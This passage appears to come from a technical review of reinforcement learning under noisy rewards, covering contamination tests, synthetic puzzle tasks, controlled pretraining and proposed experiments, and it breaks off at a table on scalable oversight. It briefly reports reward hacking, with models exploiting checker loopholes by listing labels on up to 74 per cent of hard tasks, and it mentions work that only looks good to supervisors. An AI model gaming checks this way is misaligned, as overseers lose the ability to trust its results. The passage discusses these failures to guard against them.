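The test's result depends on how much of each question the model sees. Given the first 80 per cent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 per cent of the LiveMathBench questions, probably because the last few words of a question are often predictable. Hiding at least 40 per cent of each question and comparing the completion rate with the rate on new questions reduces these false positives. The test can also miss contamination, since a model may have seen the same problem in different words.

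Randomly generated problems pass this test automatically, because no model can predict random numbers. The experimenter should test the fixed parts of the task, such as the rules, any operator names and any published examples. If a model can continue the rulebook of a supposedly invented game, the game isn't new to it.

### New numbers, familiar arithmetic

The same researchers built a generator called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They generated 1,000 problems of each length, then trained models separately on 700 five-step problems and on 700 ten-step problems.

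Many of the answers are long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, so a model almost never matches one exactly and would rarely earn an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers therefore graded the answers. If b is the right answer and a is the model's answer, then, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

If the right answer is 8,586 and the model answers 8,500, the absolute error reduces the reward by the full 0.5 and the relative error of 1 per cent reduces it by 0.005, leaving a reward of 0.495.

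With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on both five-step and ten-step problems and passed the best reward the untrained model earned in 16 attempts. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. The researchers attribute the five-step gains to formatting. Inverted rewards, which were highest for the worst answers, quickly destroyed the model's performance. Even with correct rewards, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never passed the best reward it had earned in 16 attempts before training.

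The contrast with MATH-500 is evidence that memorised questions contribute to the gains from random rewards on that benchmark. The researchers also conclude that strength in mathematics can't explain those gains. That conclusion is too strong, because random rewards also helped one of Mao and colleagues' models on synthetic arithmetic. An experiment therefore still needs a random-reward control even when its task is absent from the pretraining data.

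RandomCalculation avoids contamination because its problems are new. However, the model has already practised each operation many times, so it can improve just by making each step more reliable. The researchers describe the gain as a transfer of accurate single-step arithmetic to longer problems.

The closest noise experiment on generated problems has the same limitation. Egashira and colleagues trained models on 32,000 different sums of three to six decimal numbers, using each once. They set the difficulty so that the models began at about 20 per cent success and reached 90 per cent with an accurate checker. Moderate random noise only delayed learning. But when the checker accepted near misses as correct, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off below that of the run with an accurate checker. Because the models could already solve some of the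 sums, the experiment doesn't show how these errors affect learning when a model starts with no success.

### New combinations and new rules

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes a task that uses 24 functions for transforming strings of text, with new combinations of functions as well as new inputs. The prompts name the functions but never define them, so the model must learn what each one does during supervised training. Reinforcement learning follows, and the hardest tests use combinations that appeared in neither stage. Success on these tests shows that a model can combine functions in new ways, but not that it can learn a new function.

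A noise experiment could test both by withholding a few functions from the supervised stage. After that stage, the model would not know what those functions' names mean unless the prompt defined them. The withheld functions should follow unusual rules, because if one of them reverses a string, the model only has to learn a new name for something it can already do.

Sun and colleagues created a task with new rules by adapting *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Their text version has only two types of component. Pullers remove the colour at the front of the tape and route the robot according to that colour, and painters add a colour at the end. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, and Sun and colleagues wrote new puzzles in 14 families. In the main family, HAS, the model must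 write a program that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

Although the language is new, these puzzles can be solved with a familiar method. Programmers usually find a sequence with a finite-state machine, which tracks how much of the sequence it has matched so far. In one failed attempt printed by Sun and colleagues, the untrained Qwen model already planned such a machine, but it rejected the tape at the first mismatch instead of continuing to look. After training, the model handled mismatches correctly. Reinforcement learning may therefore have corrected a method that the model knew from ordinary programming.

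### Guesses and loopholes

A new task also needs enough plausible answers that guessing rarely succeeds. Wang, Basu and colleagues point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) that even open-ended tests can contain individual questions with few plausible answers, so an experimenter should check each question. With 1,000 equally plausible answers, blind guessing succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, which may be as often as the model succeeds by reasoning early in training. With a million such answers, a run that samples 768 answers per update would produce a correct guess about once in 1,300 updates.

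Programs are harder to guess, but their checkers can have loopholes. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic test whose checker examined only the labels a model's rule assigned to examples. After training, models listed the labels instead of working out the rule, and one model did so on up to 74 per cent of hard tasks. In *Manufactoria*, a program that rejects every tape passes every test that expects a rejection. The experimenter should run a few such trivial programs through the checker before training, and keep some test tapes out of the training reward.

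Experimenters still need to run the usual sampling and prompting controls on the model before reinforcement learning. These include putting worked solutions to other puzzles in the prompt and testing each component skill separately.

### Learning from zero success

A model may never earn a reward on a task that passes all these checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

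*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the success rate p is small, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is about G × p. In Sun and colleagues' test of HAS, 128 failed attempts at each of 100 puzzles would total 12,800 failures, which puts the average success rate below about 0.02 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At that upper limit, their batches of 48 groups of 16 would contain a useful group, with both right and wrong answers, about once every six updates. Plain GRPO stalled, so the true rate was probably much lower.

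Giving partial credit for each test passed got the model past this barrier. With partial credit alone, performance levelled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of programs fully correct. But this training gave the model a better starting point for all-or-nothing rewards. After the switch to those rewards, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 updates, then rose rapidly to nearly 100 per cent. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model went through the same long plateau and sudden rise.

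Partial credit doesn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder family that asks for colours at the front of the tape, the partial-credit score rose modestly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Training on related puzzles can replace partial credit, depending on the puzzles. One model mastered HAS after practising matching colour patterns, but another that practised comparing binary numbers did not, although the two sets of practice puzzles were about equally difficult.

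*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* also reports success with easier problems. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named endpoint. The target graphs had ten branches of ten nodes each, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved one. Methods that score intermediate steps failed because they needed later successes to calculate those scores. Partial credit in *Manufactoria* avoids this problem because the tests can rank programs even when none of them is correct.

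The researchers then made half of the training graphs easier, without changing the algorithm.

| Graphs added to the training data | Result on graphs with ten branches of ten |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five | Learned |
| Two branches of five | Not learned |
| Five branches of two | Not learned |
| All three in equal shares | Learned |

When there were only two branches, the model learned to check two and then answer. When each branch had two nodes, it could look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. Mixing all the difficulties worked and removed the need to choose the right one.

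A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five reached about 65 per cent on the target graphs. The target task therefore mostly required a longer version of a skill the model could learn from graphs it sometimes solved.

### Why a long plateau can end suddenly

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* offers a theory of such plateaus. In its simplified model, a task has L steps and d possible final answers. Let Δ be roughly the probability of choosing the right next step minus the probability of choosing an unrelated one. Then

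success rate ≈ 1/d + (1 − 1/d) × Δ^L

The first term comes from lucky guesses and the second from following the right steps. The useful part of the training signal is proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

Suppose a task has ten steps and 1,000 possible answers. When Δ is 0.3, the model follows all the right steps about six times in a million attempts but guesses the right answer about once in 1,000, so lucky guesses outnumber sound solutions by about 170 to one. In the theory, the updates from these guesses are random and uninformative. When Δ reaches 0.8, the model follows all the right steps in 11 per cent of attempts, and the useful signal is about 5,000 times stronger. Success can therefore remain too rare to notice while Δ slowly rises, then increase very quickly.

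The researchers used multiplication to test whether learning easier problems helps a model learn harder ones. A small Qwen model learned to multiply four-digit numbers within 100 updates, but when it was trained only on five-digit numbers, its success rate stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. When the training data covered a range of lengths without large gaps, the model learned progressively longer problems. With large gaps, its success rate on the longest problems stayed at zero.

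The theory assumes that the model can already perform each step and only has to learn to apply the steps in order. It therefore explains how a model could learn a new combination of steps, but not a new operation. It also leaves out checker errors, although a lucky guess has the same effect as a false positive. Extra false positives should therefore do the most harm during the plateau, when sound solutions are rarest.

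### Adding noise at different stages

An experiment could test this by adding the same noise at different stages of one training run, which no published study has done. HAS is a suitable task because accurate rewards are known to work on it and the run has three clear stages: a warm-up with partial credit, a long search with all-or-nothing rewards, and the period after take-off. The search stage would end when the true success rate on new puzzles passed 10 per cent.

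| Run | Warm-up | Search | After take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Early noise | Noisy | Accurate | Accurate |
| Search noise | Accurate | Noisy | Accurate |
| Late noise | Accurate | Accurate | Noisy |
| Constant noise | Noisy | Noisy | Noisy |

Each noisy run needs a random-reward control, in which the experimenter shuffles the noisy rewards within each group at the same stage. If the control for the search-noise run also improved sharply, the warm-up would account for most of the improvement, and the later success couldn't count as learning from noisy rewards.

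"The same noise" needs a careful definition, because the warm-up uses fractional rewards and the later stages use only 0 and 1. Flipping each test result separately, one of the methods Plesner and colleagues used, would affect these stages very differently. With ten tests and a 10 per cent flip rate, a correct program would pass all ten only 35 per cent of the time, so noise that is mild in the warm-up would produce a 65 per cent false-negative rate in the search.

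A better rule is to replace an answer's reward r with 1 − r 10 per cent of the time. The average reward is then 0.1 + 0.8r at every stage. But the noisy rewards still track the true ones much less closely during the search. The correlation between them is 0.8 in the warm-up if the partial scores average one half. It falls to 0.08 during the search, when 0.1 per cent of programs are right, and returns to 0.8 when half of them are.

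### True and false rewards during the search

Sun and colleagues' batches contained 768 programs. With a false-negative rate of 10 per cent, an average batch in the search would contain these rewards:

| True success rate | Right programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded (10% false positives) | Wrong programs rewarded (1% false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9 | 76 | 7.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 77 | 7.7 |
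| 0.01% | 0.07 | 77 | 7.7 |

If the success rate stayed at 0.1 per cent for 450 updates, a checker with 10 per cent error rates would reward about 310 right programs and 34,500 wrong ones. To reward as many right programs as wrong ones, the checker would have to accept fewer than one in 1,100 wrong programs.

At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, this noise also raises the average number of groups that affect the model from 0.8 to about 39 out of 48, and almost all of those groups reinforce wrong programs.

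GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so a flaw that every program in the group shares gets no net reinforcement. But the model could still drift from the useful starting point it got from the warm-up. The search is fragile even without checker errors. As *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains, when a group has only one success, the positive part of the update depends on a single answer, with no others to average out its peculiarities.

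In the take-off calculation for groups of 16, error rates of 10 per cent each way reduce the average push towards rare right answers by a factor of 1.7. If only the average matters, as in Rad and colleagues' theory, noise should lengthen the search from 450 updates to about 770. Runs of up to 2,000 updates would be long enough to detect that delay. If most of the noisy runs hadn't taken off by then, the random pushes would be the likely cause. Noise introduced late in training should do much less damage, because by then the model resembles those in the published experiments.

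If search noise prevented take-off and late noise did little harm, the published tolerance figures would apply only to models that can already do the task. If search noise caused only the predicted delay, and the random-reward partner stayed near zero, that would be good evidence that a model can turn rare successes into a reliable skill even when most rewards are false. The effect of early noise is harder to predict, since it might only slow the warm-up or might leave the model in a state from which the search never succeeds.

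A further set of runs should replace the random errors with a realistic flaw in the checker. The experimenter could remove every test in which the target sequence appears after a false start, so that the checker would accept programs that stop searching at the first mismatch. The untrained model made this same mistake. Egashira and colleagues' results with near misses suggest that training would converge on the flawed method and stop improving.

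The full design has nine settings, so three repeats would take 27 runs. Sun and colleagues used 16 H100 processors for about three days per 1,000 updates. At that rate, 27 runs of 1,000 updates would take roughly 31,000 processor-hours, and more if the noisy searches run longer. A pilot on the star-graph task would need less computing time, since each of its runs took at most 96 processor-hours. The experimenter could also add noise to the rewards for only the easy graphs or only the hard ones, to test whether accurate rewards on easy problems can help the model learn hard ones despite noisy rewards.

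### Objections to synthetic tasks

Critics can argue that no invented task is wholly new, because a language model can assemble the solution from things it already knows. HAS shows that this concern is fair. An experimenter who tests the components separately can make a more precise claim, such as "the model learned to combine these skills under noise" or "the model learned this operation under noise". Withheld functions with unusual rules come closest to testing the second claim, but the experimenter must control the pretraining data to rule out a related skill in it.

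Partial credit is also a form of supervision, because it shows which wrong programs are closer to correct. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects answers doesn't provide that information. *CoRPO* (2025) treats it as a defect of GRPO that a failed answer gets a positive advantage whenever it beats a poor group average, but the warm-up relies on this property to improve the model. The search-noise run and the clean run share an accurate warm-up, so partial credit can't explain a difference between them. However, if the search-noise run succeeded, it would show only that noisy rewards can complete learning that accurate partial credit started. Replacing the warm-up with easier puzzles would avoid this limitation, because they need only right-or-wrong verdicts.

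The results may not carry over to natural tasks. Each puzzle family has an exact checker, thousands of similar problems and a single method that solves them all, while experts' work and mistakes are more varied. Sun and colleagues found limits to transfer even within programming. After training on simulations of bouncing balls, their model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined familiar features in new ways, but almost none that required a different kind of solution.

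These differences mostly make synthetic tasks the easier case. If random noise stopped a model from learning a uniform family of puzzles, there would be little reason to expect it to learn varied work from rewards that contain an expert's repeated mistakes. The exception is that natural tasks may have more easy, similar tasks from which a model can learn. Success on puzzles would be weaker evidence than failure, because it would show that learning under noise is possible but not how common it is. Repeating the experiment on several unrelated families would strengthen the evidence, especially if some of them allowed no partial credit.

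## Models pretrained under controlled conditions

An invented task can still draw on skills that a model learned in pretraining. Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, and a corpus of trillions of tokens would be too large to search for every related skill. Training a small model from scratch avoids this problem. The experimenter writes the whole corpus and decides how many examples of each skill it contains, so they can vary that number between models while keeping everything else the same, just as they can vary the noise rate.

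Several teams have used this method, or a similar one, to study what reinforcement learning adds to earlier training. None varied the error rate of the reward, but their results still help in planning a noise experiment. Noise is worth testing only where a model can learn from accurate rewards, and that depends heavily on the model's earlier training data.

### Arithmetic problems with a known history

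Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models only on generated arithmetic problems. Each problem starts as a dependency graph, a diagram that links every quantity to the quantities needed to calculate it. The generator fills in numbers and turns the graph into a story about zoos, schools or film festivals. One story lists facts about the schools in three cities and asks how many public high schools one of the cities has. The number of arithmetic operations in the graph sets the difficulty.

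The researchers used separate data for each training stage. In the main experiments, models first trained on 10 billion tokens of worked problems with two to ten operations. Some models then went through mid-training, which continued next-word prediction on harder problems. The last stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 200,000 samples.

To score an answer, a program rebuilds the graph from the model's written solution. A step is correct only if the model used the right earlier quantities and got the right value. The problem counts as solved only if every required step and the final number are correct. All the pass@k scores use this rule, so a correct final number reached through wrong steps doesn't raise them.

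Reinforcement learning worked best on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems beyond the pretraining range. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model almost never solved before reinforcement learning. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little, because the reward soon stopped rising. On problems with ten operations or fewer, pass@1 improved but pass@128 did not.

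Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles Yue and colleagues' results with those of their critics, because the two sides tested problems of different difficulty. That is plausible, but pass@128 was already close to its maximum on the easier problems, so it had little room to rise. The gains on longer problems may also come largely from the model performing each familiar operation more reliably.

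### How much exposure was enough

The most relevant experiment varied the amount of pretraining data about one of the story settings. The pretraining data included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but its school problems had only two operations. During reinforcement learning, half of the problems were about schools, with up to 20 operations.

| Share of school problems in pretraining | School problems after reinforcement learning |
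|---|---|
| 0% | No transfer |
| 0.1% | No transfer |
| 1% | Strong performance, even with 20 operations |
| 10% | Strong performance |

The gain in pass@128 reached 60 points. At 0 and 0.1 per cent, the reward never rose during training even though every reward was accurate, so the researchers would have learned nothing by adding noise to those runs.

The 1 per cent threshold depends on how varied the pretraining examples are. In another experiment, school problems again made up only 0.1 per cent of pretraining but covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations. The model then transferred well to school problems even when reinforcement learning included none.

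Models that see more of the harder problems in pretraining also have less left to learn from reinforcement learning. When the researchers varied the share of these problems in pretraining, reinforcement learning helped most at an intermediate share of 20 per cent, where it raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. A noise experiment should therefore compare each noisy run with an accurate-reward run from the same starting model. Comparing raw gains would make a well-prepared model look insensitive to feedback when it had little left to gain.

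Mid-training is another form of exposure, and outsiders usually know little about it. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mid-training may explain why Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning better than Llama models do. It might also explain why Qwen tolerates noisy rewards better, which would fit the earlier finding that Llama improved under heavy noise only after continued pretraining.

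The study's closest test of reward noise varied what earned a reward. Rewarding only a correct final number also rewards answers that reach it through a wrong step. Adding step scores to the reward raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. This suggests that such false positives do some harm, but they came from the model's own shortcuts, and the study did not set their rate.

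### New strategies from familiar steps

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) takes all its training data from a made-up grammar with 20 letters. Each letter expands into one or more strings. If b expands to dff, then dff contracts to b. The researchers pretrained a small model on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In reinforcement learning, they gave it a long string to contract, step by step, into one target letter.

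The model could use up to 256 tokens for each answer. A solution with one contraction per step fits within that limit at the easiest level but exceeds it by one more step at each higher level, so those levels require a shortcut. The pretrained model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved ten problems at the easiest level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning on the three easiest levels, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

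The reward checked the format and the final letter but not the steps in between, so the model could earn it with an invalid shortcut. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore checked every step afterwards. Early in training, the successful answers consisted mostly of ordinary contractions. After about 5,000 updates, the model began merging several consecutive contractions into one valid step, and by about 12,500 updates these merged steps outnumbered the ordinary ones. Later it also learned to carry out independent contractions at the same time.

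A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to copy its own rewarded answers in full. It improved faster at first, then levelled off, and produced many more invalid shortcuts. GRPO did better because it also uses the failures. Suppose n of the G answers in a group earn a reward, and a habit such as an invalid shortcut appears in k₊ of the rewarded answers and k₋ of the others. GRPO's push towards that habit is proportional to

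√(n(G − n)) × (k₊/n − k₋/(G − n))

A habit that is more common among failures gets a negative push, even if some successful answers contain it.

The formula can also be used to roughly estimate the effect of random noise, which the researchers didn't test. Noise would weaken GRPO's push towards a useful habit, most of all on rarely solved problems, but on average GRPO would still favour the habit. Rejection fine-tuning would do much worse. If the model solved a problem 1 per cent of the time, and the reward misjudged 10 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, about 92 per cent of the answers used for fine-tuning would be wrong.

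Exposure has to be defined by more than the share of contractions in the pretraining data. The researchers made two corpora with similar shares of contractions, but contractions followed one another more often in one of them. Only the model trained on that corpus later developed shortcuts reliably. The other behaved like a model that had seen far fewer contractions.

In this study, reinforcement learning created a shorter way to combine known steps. The pretrained model couldn't solve the hardest problems within the token limit, but it might have solved some of them with more tokens. The study is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies, but it doesn't show that rewards can teach a model an operation it lacks.

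### When a component is missing

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) deliberately left component skills out of some models' fine-tuning. They invented biographies of people connected by 39 kinds of relation, such as spouse or business partner. Some questions required facts that the model had memorised, some required facts given in the prompt, and the combined questions required both. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen-2.5-1.5B on different sets of questions, then trained every copy by reinforcement learning on the same 12,800 combined questions, with all-or-nothing rewards.

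The copy trained on both separate skills improved its accuracy from 35 to 73 per cent on combined questions with familiar patterns, and from 24 to 51 per cent on questions involving a relation absent from the training questions. Copies trained on only one skill did not generalise well. Copies that had practised some combined questions instead also failed to generalise well, although they started with about the same accuracy as the copy with both skills.

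That last comparison is a problem for Rad and colleagues' equation, which predicts that models with equal success rates will learn equally fast. The models were matched only on average accuracy, so they may have differed on individual questions. Still, the result suggests that a model's starting success rate leaves out something important about what it is ready to learn.

Reinforcement learning achieved little after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on the separate skills and much more after 2,000, although the extra fine-tuning had raised the model's accuracy on combined questions only moderately.

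Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created a new skill, because the model with both components stayed ahead of its untrained version even with 512 attempts per question. But 50 combined examples were enough to improve that model significantly, with either reinforcement learning or ordinary fine-tuning, which points towards elicitation of an existing skill. The copy trained only on facts in the prompt may have failed because it had not memorised the facts it needed. The experiment also began with a released model, so the researchers controlled its exposure to the invented people but not to reasoning about relations in general.

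### Easy examples and uninformative rewards

A model that has the component skills of a task may still not learn it through reinforcement learning if every training problem is too long. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a very simple model and task. The model is given two chains of n points each and a starting point on one of them. It writes one point at a time, stops when it reaches the end of either chain, and is rewarded if that chain is the one it started on.

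If a share c of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end and the rest start far away, the model learns to step forward with an error of at most ε per step. The time this takes grows no faster than n²/(cε²). If every example starts far from the end, the model stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. The proof also assumes that the model begins with a slight preference for stepping forwards over backwards, so even the positive result requires some initial ability.

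Without easy examples, the model earns rewards often, but they are almost useless for learning. On a long chain, an untrained model nearly always jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. It therefore earns a reward about half the time, whether or not its individual steps were good. Near the end of a chain, a single forward step can decide the outcome, so the reward gives information about that step.

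Adding random checker errors to this theory changes the average reward from R to a + J × R, where a is the false-positive rate, and so multiplies the average gradient by J. Learning with easy examples should then take 1/J times as long, and learning without them should remain infeasible. But the theory assumes that training follows the exact average gradient, so it leaves out the randomness of small groups.

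Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the role of easy examples using arithmetic problems similar to those of Zhang and colleagues. The first model below was general-purpose, and they pretrained the second only on easier problems of the same kind.

| Difficulty of training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tested at level 15 | Small pretrained model, tested at level 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Test level only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
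| All levels up to the test level | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Easier levels only (up to 10 or 17) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Both models did much better on hard problems after training on easier ones than after training on the hard problems themselves. A noise experiment that used only hard problems could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to noise.

### Skills that later training may not supply

Large-scale pretraining doesn't guarantee even simple component skills. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text, then tested them on a short puzzle. The prompt gave three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, named which of the first three was born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of one person in the second group. Guessing among the three years succeeds a third of the time, and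 almost every model scored within five percentage points of that. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the facts.

Allen-Zhu argues that such skills are hard to add after pretraining. In earlier controlled work, fine-tuning didn't teach a model pretrained on error-free mathematics to correct errors unless the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. This only indirectly supports the view that reinforcement learning needs a capable starting point, because the 2025 study ran no reinforcement learning and the earlier work fine-tuned the model on examples.

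### Noise at other stages of training

Two other studies added noise, but not to the reward. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing combinations of exposure and noise. In its mathematical model, a simple network learns features from unlabelled pretraining data, and a second network uses those features to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. The second network learns first from labels that are sometimes wrong, then from a reward for getting the whole series right.

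More pretraining data reduced the extra error caused by wrong labels. The error that remained after all later training also fell, with the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving it took four times as much data. Patel and colleagues found that noisier labels made it worthwhile to spend more computing on reinforcement learning. But the rewards were always accurate, unlike the feedback in the other later stage, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning tolerates noise.

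*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a test with noise in the pretraining data. Moderate noise left most of the learning patterns intact. One type of noise mainly lowered the model's starting point and had little effect on how much reinforcement learning it then needed. When any token could be wrong, errors accumulated over long chains of reasoning.

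### The missing experiment

No published study has varied both exposure to component skills and errors in the reward in the same experiment. The design proposed here uses Zhang and colleagues' problem generator and adds two invented operations that no corpus contains. Each operation takes two whole numbers from 0 to 22 and produces a third. For example, an operation with a made-up name might take a and b and return the remainder when a² + 3b is divided by 23.

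The pretraining corpus would include the invented operations only in one-step problems. The experimenter would make three versions of it and fill any remaining space with ordinary arithmetic.

| Exposure | One-step examples in pretraining | Accuracy on one step before reinforcement learning | Uses per problem for about 4% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A few, with random results | 4% | 1 |
| Trace | The same number, with correct results | 35% | 3 |
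| Ample | Many, with correct results | 80% | 14 |

The first model can learn from the random results where to write an answer, but not how the operation works, so it should guess and be right once in 23 attempts. Finding how many examples produce the other two accuracies would require pilot runs. The number may be small, because each operation has only 529 possible pairs of numbers. If an example takes 50 tokens, 1 per cent of a 10-billion-token corpus would contain each pair about 1,900 times.

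Reinforcement learning would use problems that combine the two operations, along with enough one-step problems for every model to earn some rewards. An accurate checker would reward an answer only if every step was right. Two noisy versions would flip the checker's result on individual answers, as Rad and colleagues did. One would have 20 per cent false negatives and the other 20 per cent false positives. A control would shuffle the rewards from the false-positive version within each group.

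Another version would reward any correct final number, even if the model made mistakes in reaching it. Scoring the steps separately would show how many rewards went to flawed solutions. With only 23 possible answers, models would often be right by chance. If a model got every step right in 4 per cent of attempts, about another 4 per cent of attempts would reach the right number by chance, so roughly half the rewards would go to flawed solutions.

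Exposure and starting success normally rise together, so an experiment on a single set of problems couldn't show which of them made a model tolerant of noise. A second set of runs should therefore use the problem lengths in the last column, which give all three models about the same starting success rate. Longer problems may be harder to learn from for other reasons, but comparing each model's noisy runs with its run on accurate rewards would help account for this.

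The experiment has three levels of exposure, five reward versions, two sets of problems and five repeats, so it needs 150 runs of reinforcement learning. Each repeat should start from a separately pretrained model, because Mao and colleagues found that nearby checkpoints can respond very differently to the same rewards. That adds 15 pretraining runs. According to Allen-Zhu, pretraining a model of this size takes 10 to 128 hours on an H100 processor. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a run of reinforcement learning uses about 42 per cent as much computing as pretraining. The total would be roughly 800 to 10,000 processor-hours.

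### What the two explanations predict

One explanation of the published results is that a model can learn from noisy rewards only if pretraining has already taught it the component skills. A competing explanation is that learning depends only on the model's starting success rate and the checker, and that familiar tasks look robust to noise because models already succeed at them fairly often.

If the rival explanation is right, the large-group version of Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that a model should take about 1.8 times as long to go from 4 per cent success to 50 per cent with 20 per cent false positives as it would with none. The table applies to the runs with matched starting success.

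| Explanation | Slowdown with ample exposure | Slowdown with trace exposure | Slowdown with no exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting success decides | About 1.8 | About 1.8 | About 1.8 |
| Prior exposure decides | 1.8 or less | Larger | Much larger, or no learning at all |

Cheng and colleagues' result makes the second row somewhat more likely, since their models started with similar scores but learned very differently. But they used only accurate rewards, and a model that learns more slowly isn't necessarily more sensitive to noise.

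The model with no exposure matters most because its pretraining data contained no information about the operations, so it can't have a hidden ability to perform them. If it learned them under noise while the matching model trained on shuffled rewards stayed at chance, the noisy rewards must have taught it something new. The experimenter should also leave some pairs of numbers out of reinforcement learning and test the model on them afterwards. Success on those pairs would show that the model had learned the operation and not just a list of results.

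If this model failed even with accurate rewards, the result would tell us nothing about the effect of noise. That is a real risk, because Zhang and colleagues' models failed at zero exposure. However, their models faced an unfamiliar setting whose problems often needed many operations, whereas this model would also get one-step problems and earn a reward about once in 23 attempts. The result would be more informative if this model failed only with noisy rewards and the trace model still learned with them, because that would mean a few correct examples in pretraining can determine whether noisy rewards work.

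### What small models can show about large ones

Small models are most useful for comparisons. Allen-Zhu trained 64 larger models partly to check predictions from synthetic experiments on models with fewer than 100 million parameters. In those experiments, models did better with Canon layers, a small addition that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. The benefit was hard to see in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, but it was clear in models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on at least a trillion tokens. A small experiment on a well-chosen task had therefore revealed an effect that a larger one missed. It is not known whether small experiments can reveal differences in noise tolerance in the same way.

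Some of the findings about reinforcement learning have also held in larger models. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and in a small Llama model. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their study with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, hiding the names of the logical operations so that the model had to learn the operations in fine-tuning. At the four levels where the ordinary solution was too long, the fine-tuned model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. It also applied one shortcut that training had never required in seven of the nine cases where it could, but it never used a shortcut with a different structure.

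Thresholds are much less likely to carry over. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 1 per cent of pretraining was about 100 million tokens, which would be 0.001 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Nobody knows whether the share or the absolute number matters more, and this probably depends on how many related skills the model learns from the rest of the corpus. Plesner and colleagues say that their tests are too few to establish a common noise threshold across subjects, even among released models.

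Larger models might tolerate noise better or worse. They can work from a prompt's definition of an unfamiliar operation, which a model pretrained on generated arithmetic probably can't do, but they can also memorise more wrong labels. Running the proposed design at 30 million, 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters would show whether the difference between the no-exposure and ample-exposure models grows or shrinks with size. A final test could fine-tune a released model on the invented operations, in the three amounts, and then add the same reward errors. That would give up full control of pretraining, but if the small and large models gave different results, the small ones would be a poor guide to training with expert feedback.

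## Sparse expert checks on novice-level models

In the designs described so far, a program marks every answer. On fuzzy tasks, people would have to mark the answers. An expert who spends ten minutes on each answer needs about 330 hours to check 2,000, while a single training run can produce 100,000. The fourth design tests whether so few verdicts, some of them wrong, can teach a model to do work it can't yet do.

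### Sandwiching

Researchers often study scarce oversight with an experiment called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. They choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get the model to do the task reliably without the experts' help, and the experts judge the result at the end. In the comments on the post, one reader argues that the most likely failure is a model whose work looks good to its supervisors but isn't. Another supports keeping the experts out of training altogether, which makes their final judgement independent of it.

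Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat model. Five people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many specialist subjects. Five others answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test, and had five minutes for each story of about 5,000 words. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and 100 without it.

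| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with a time limit |
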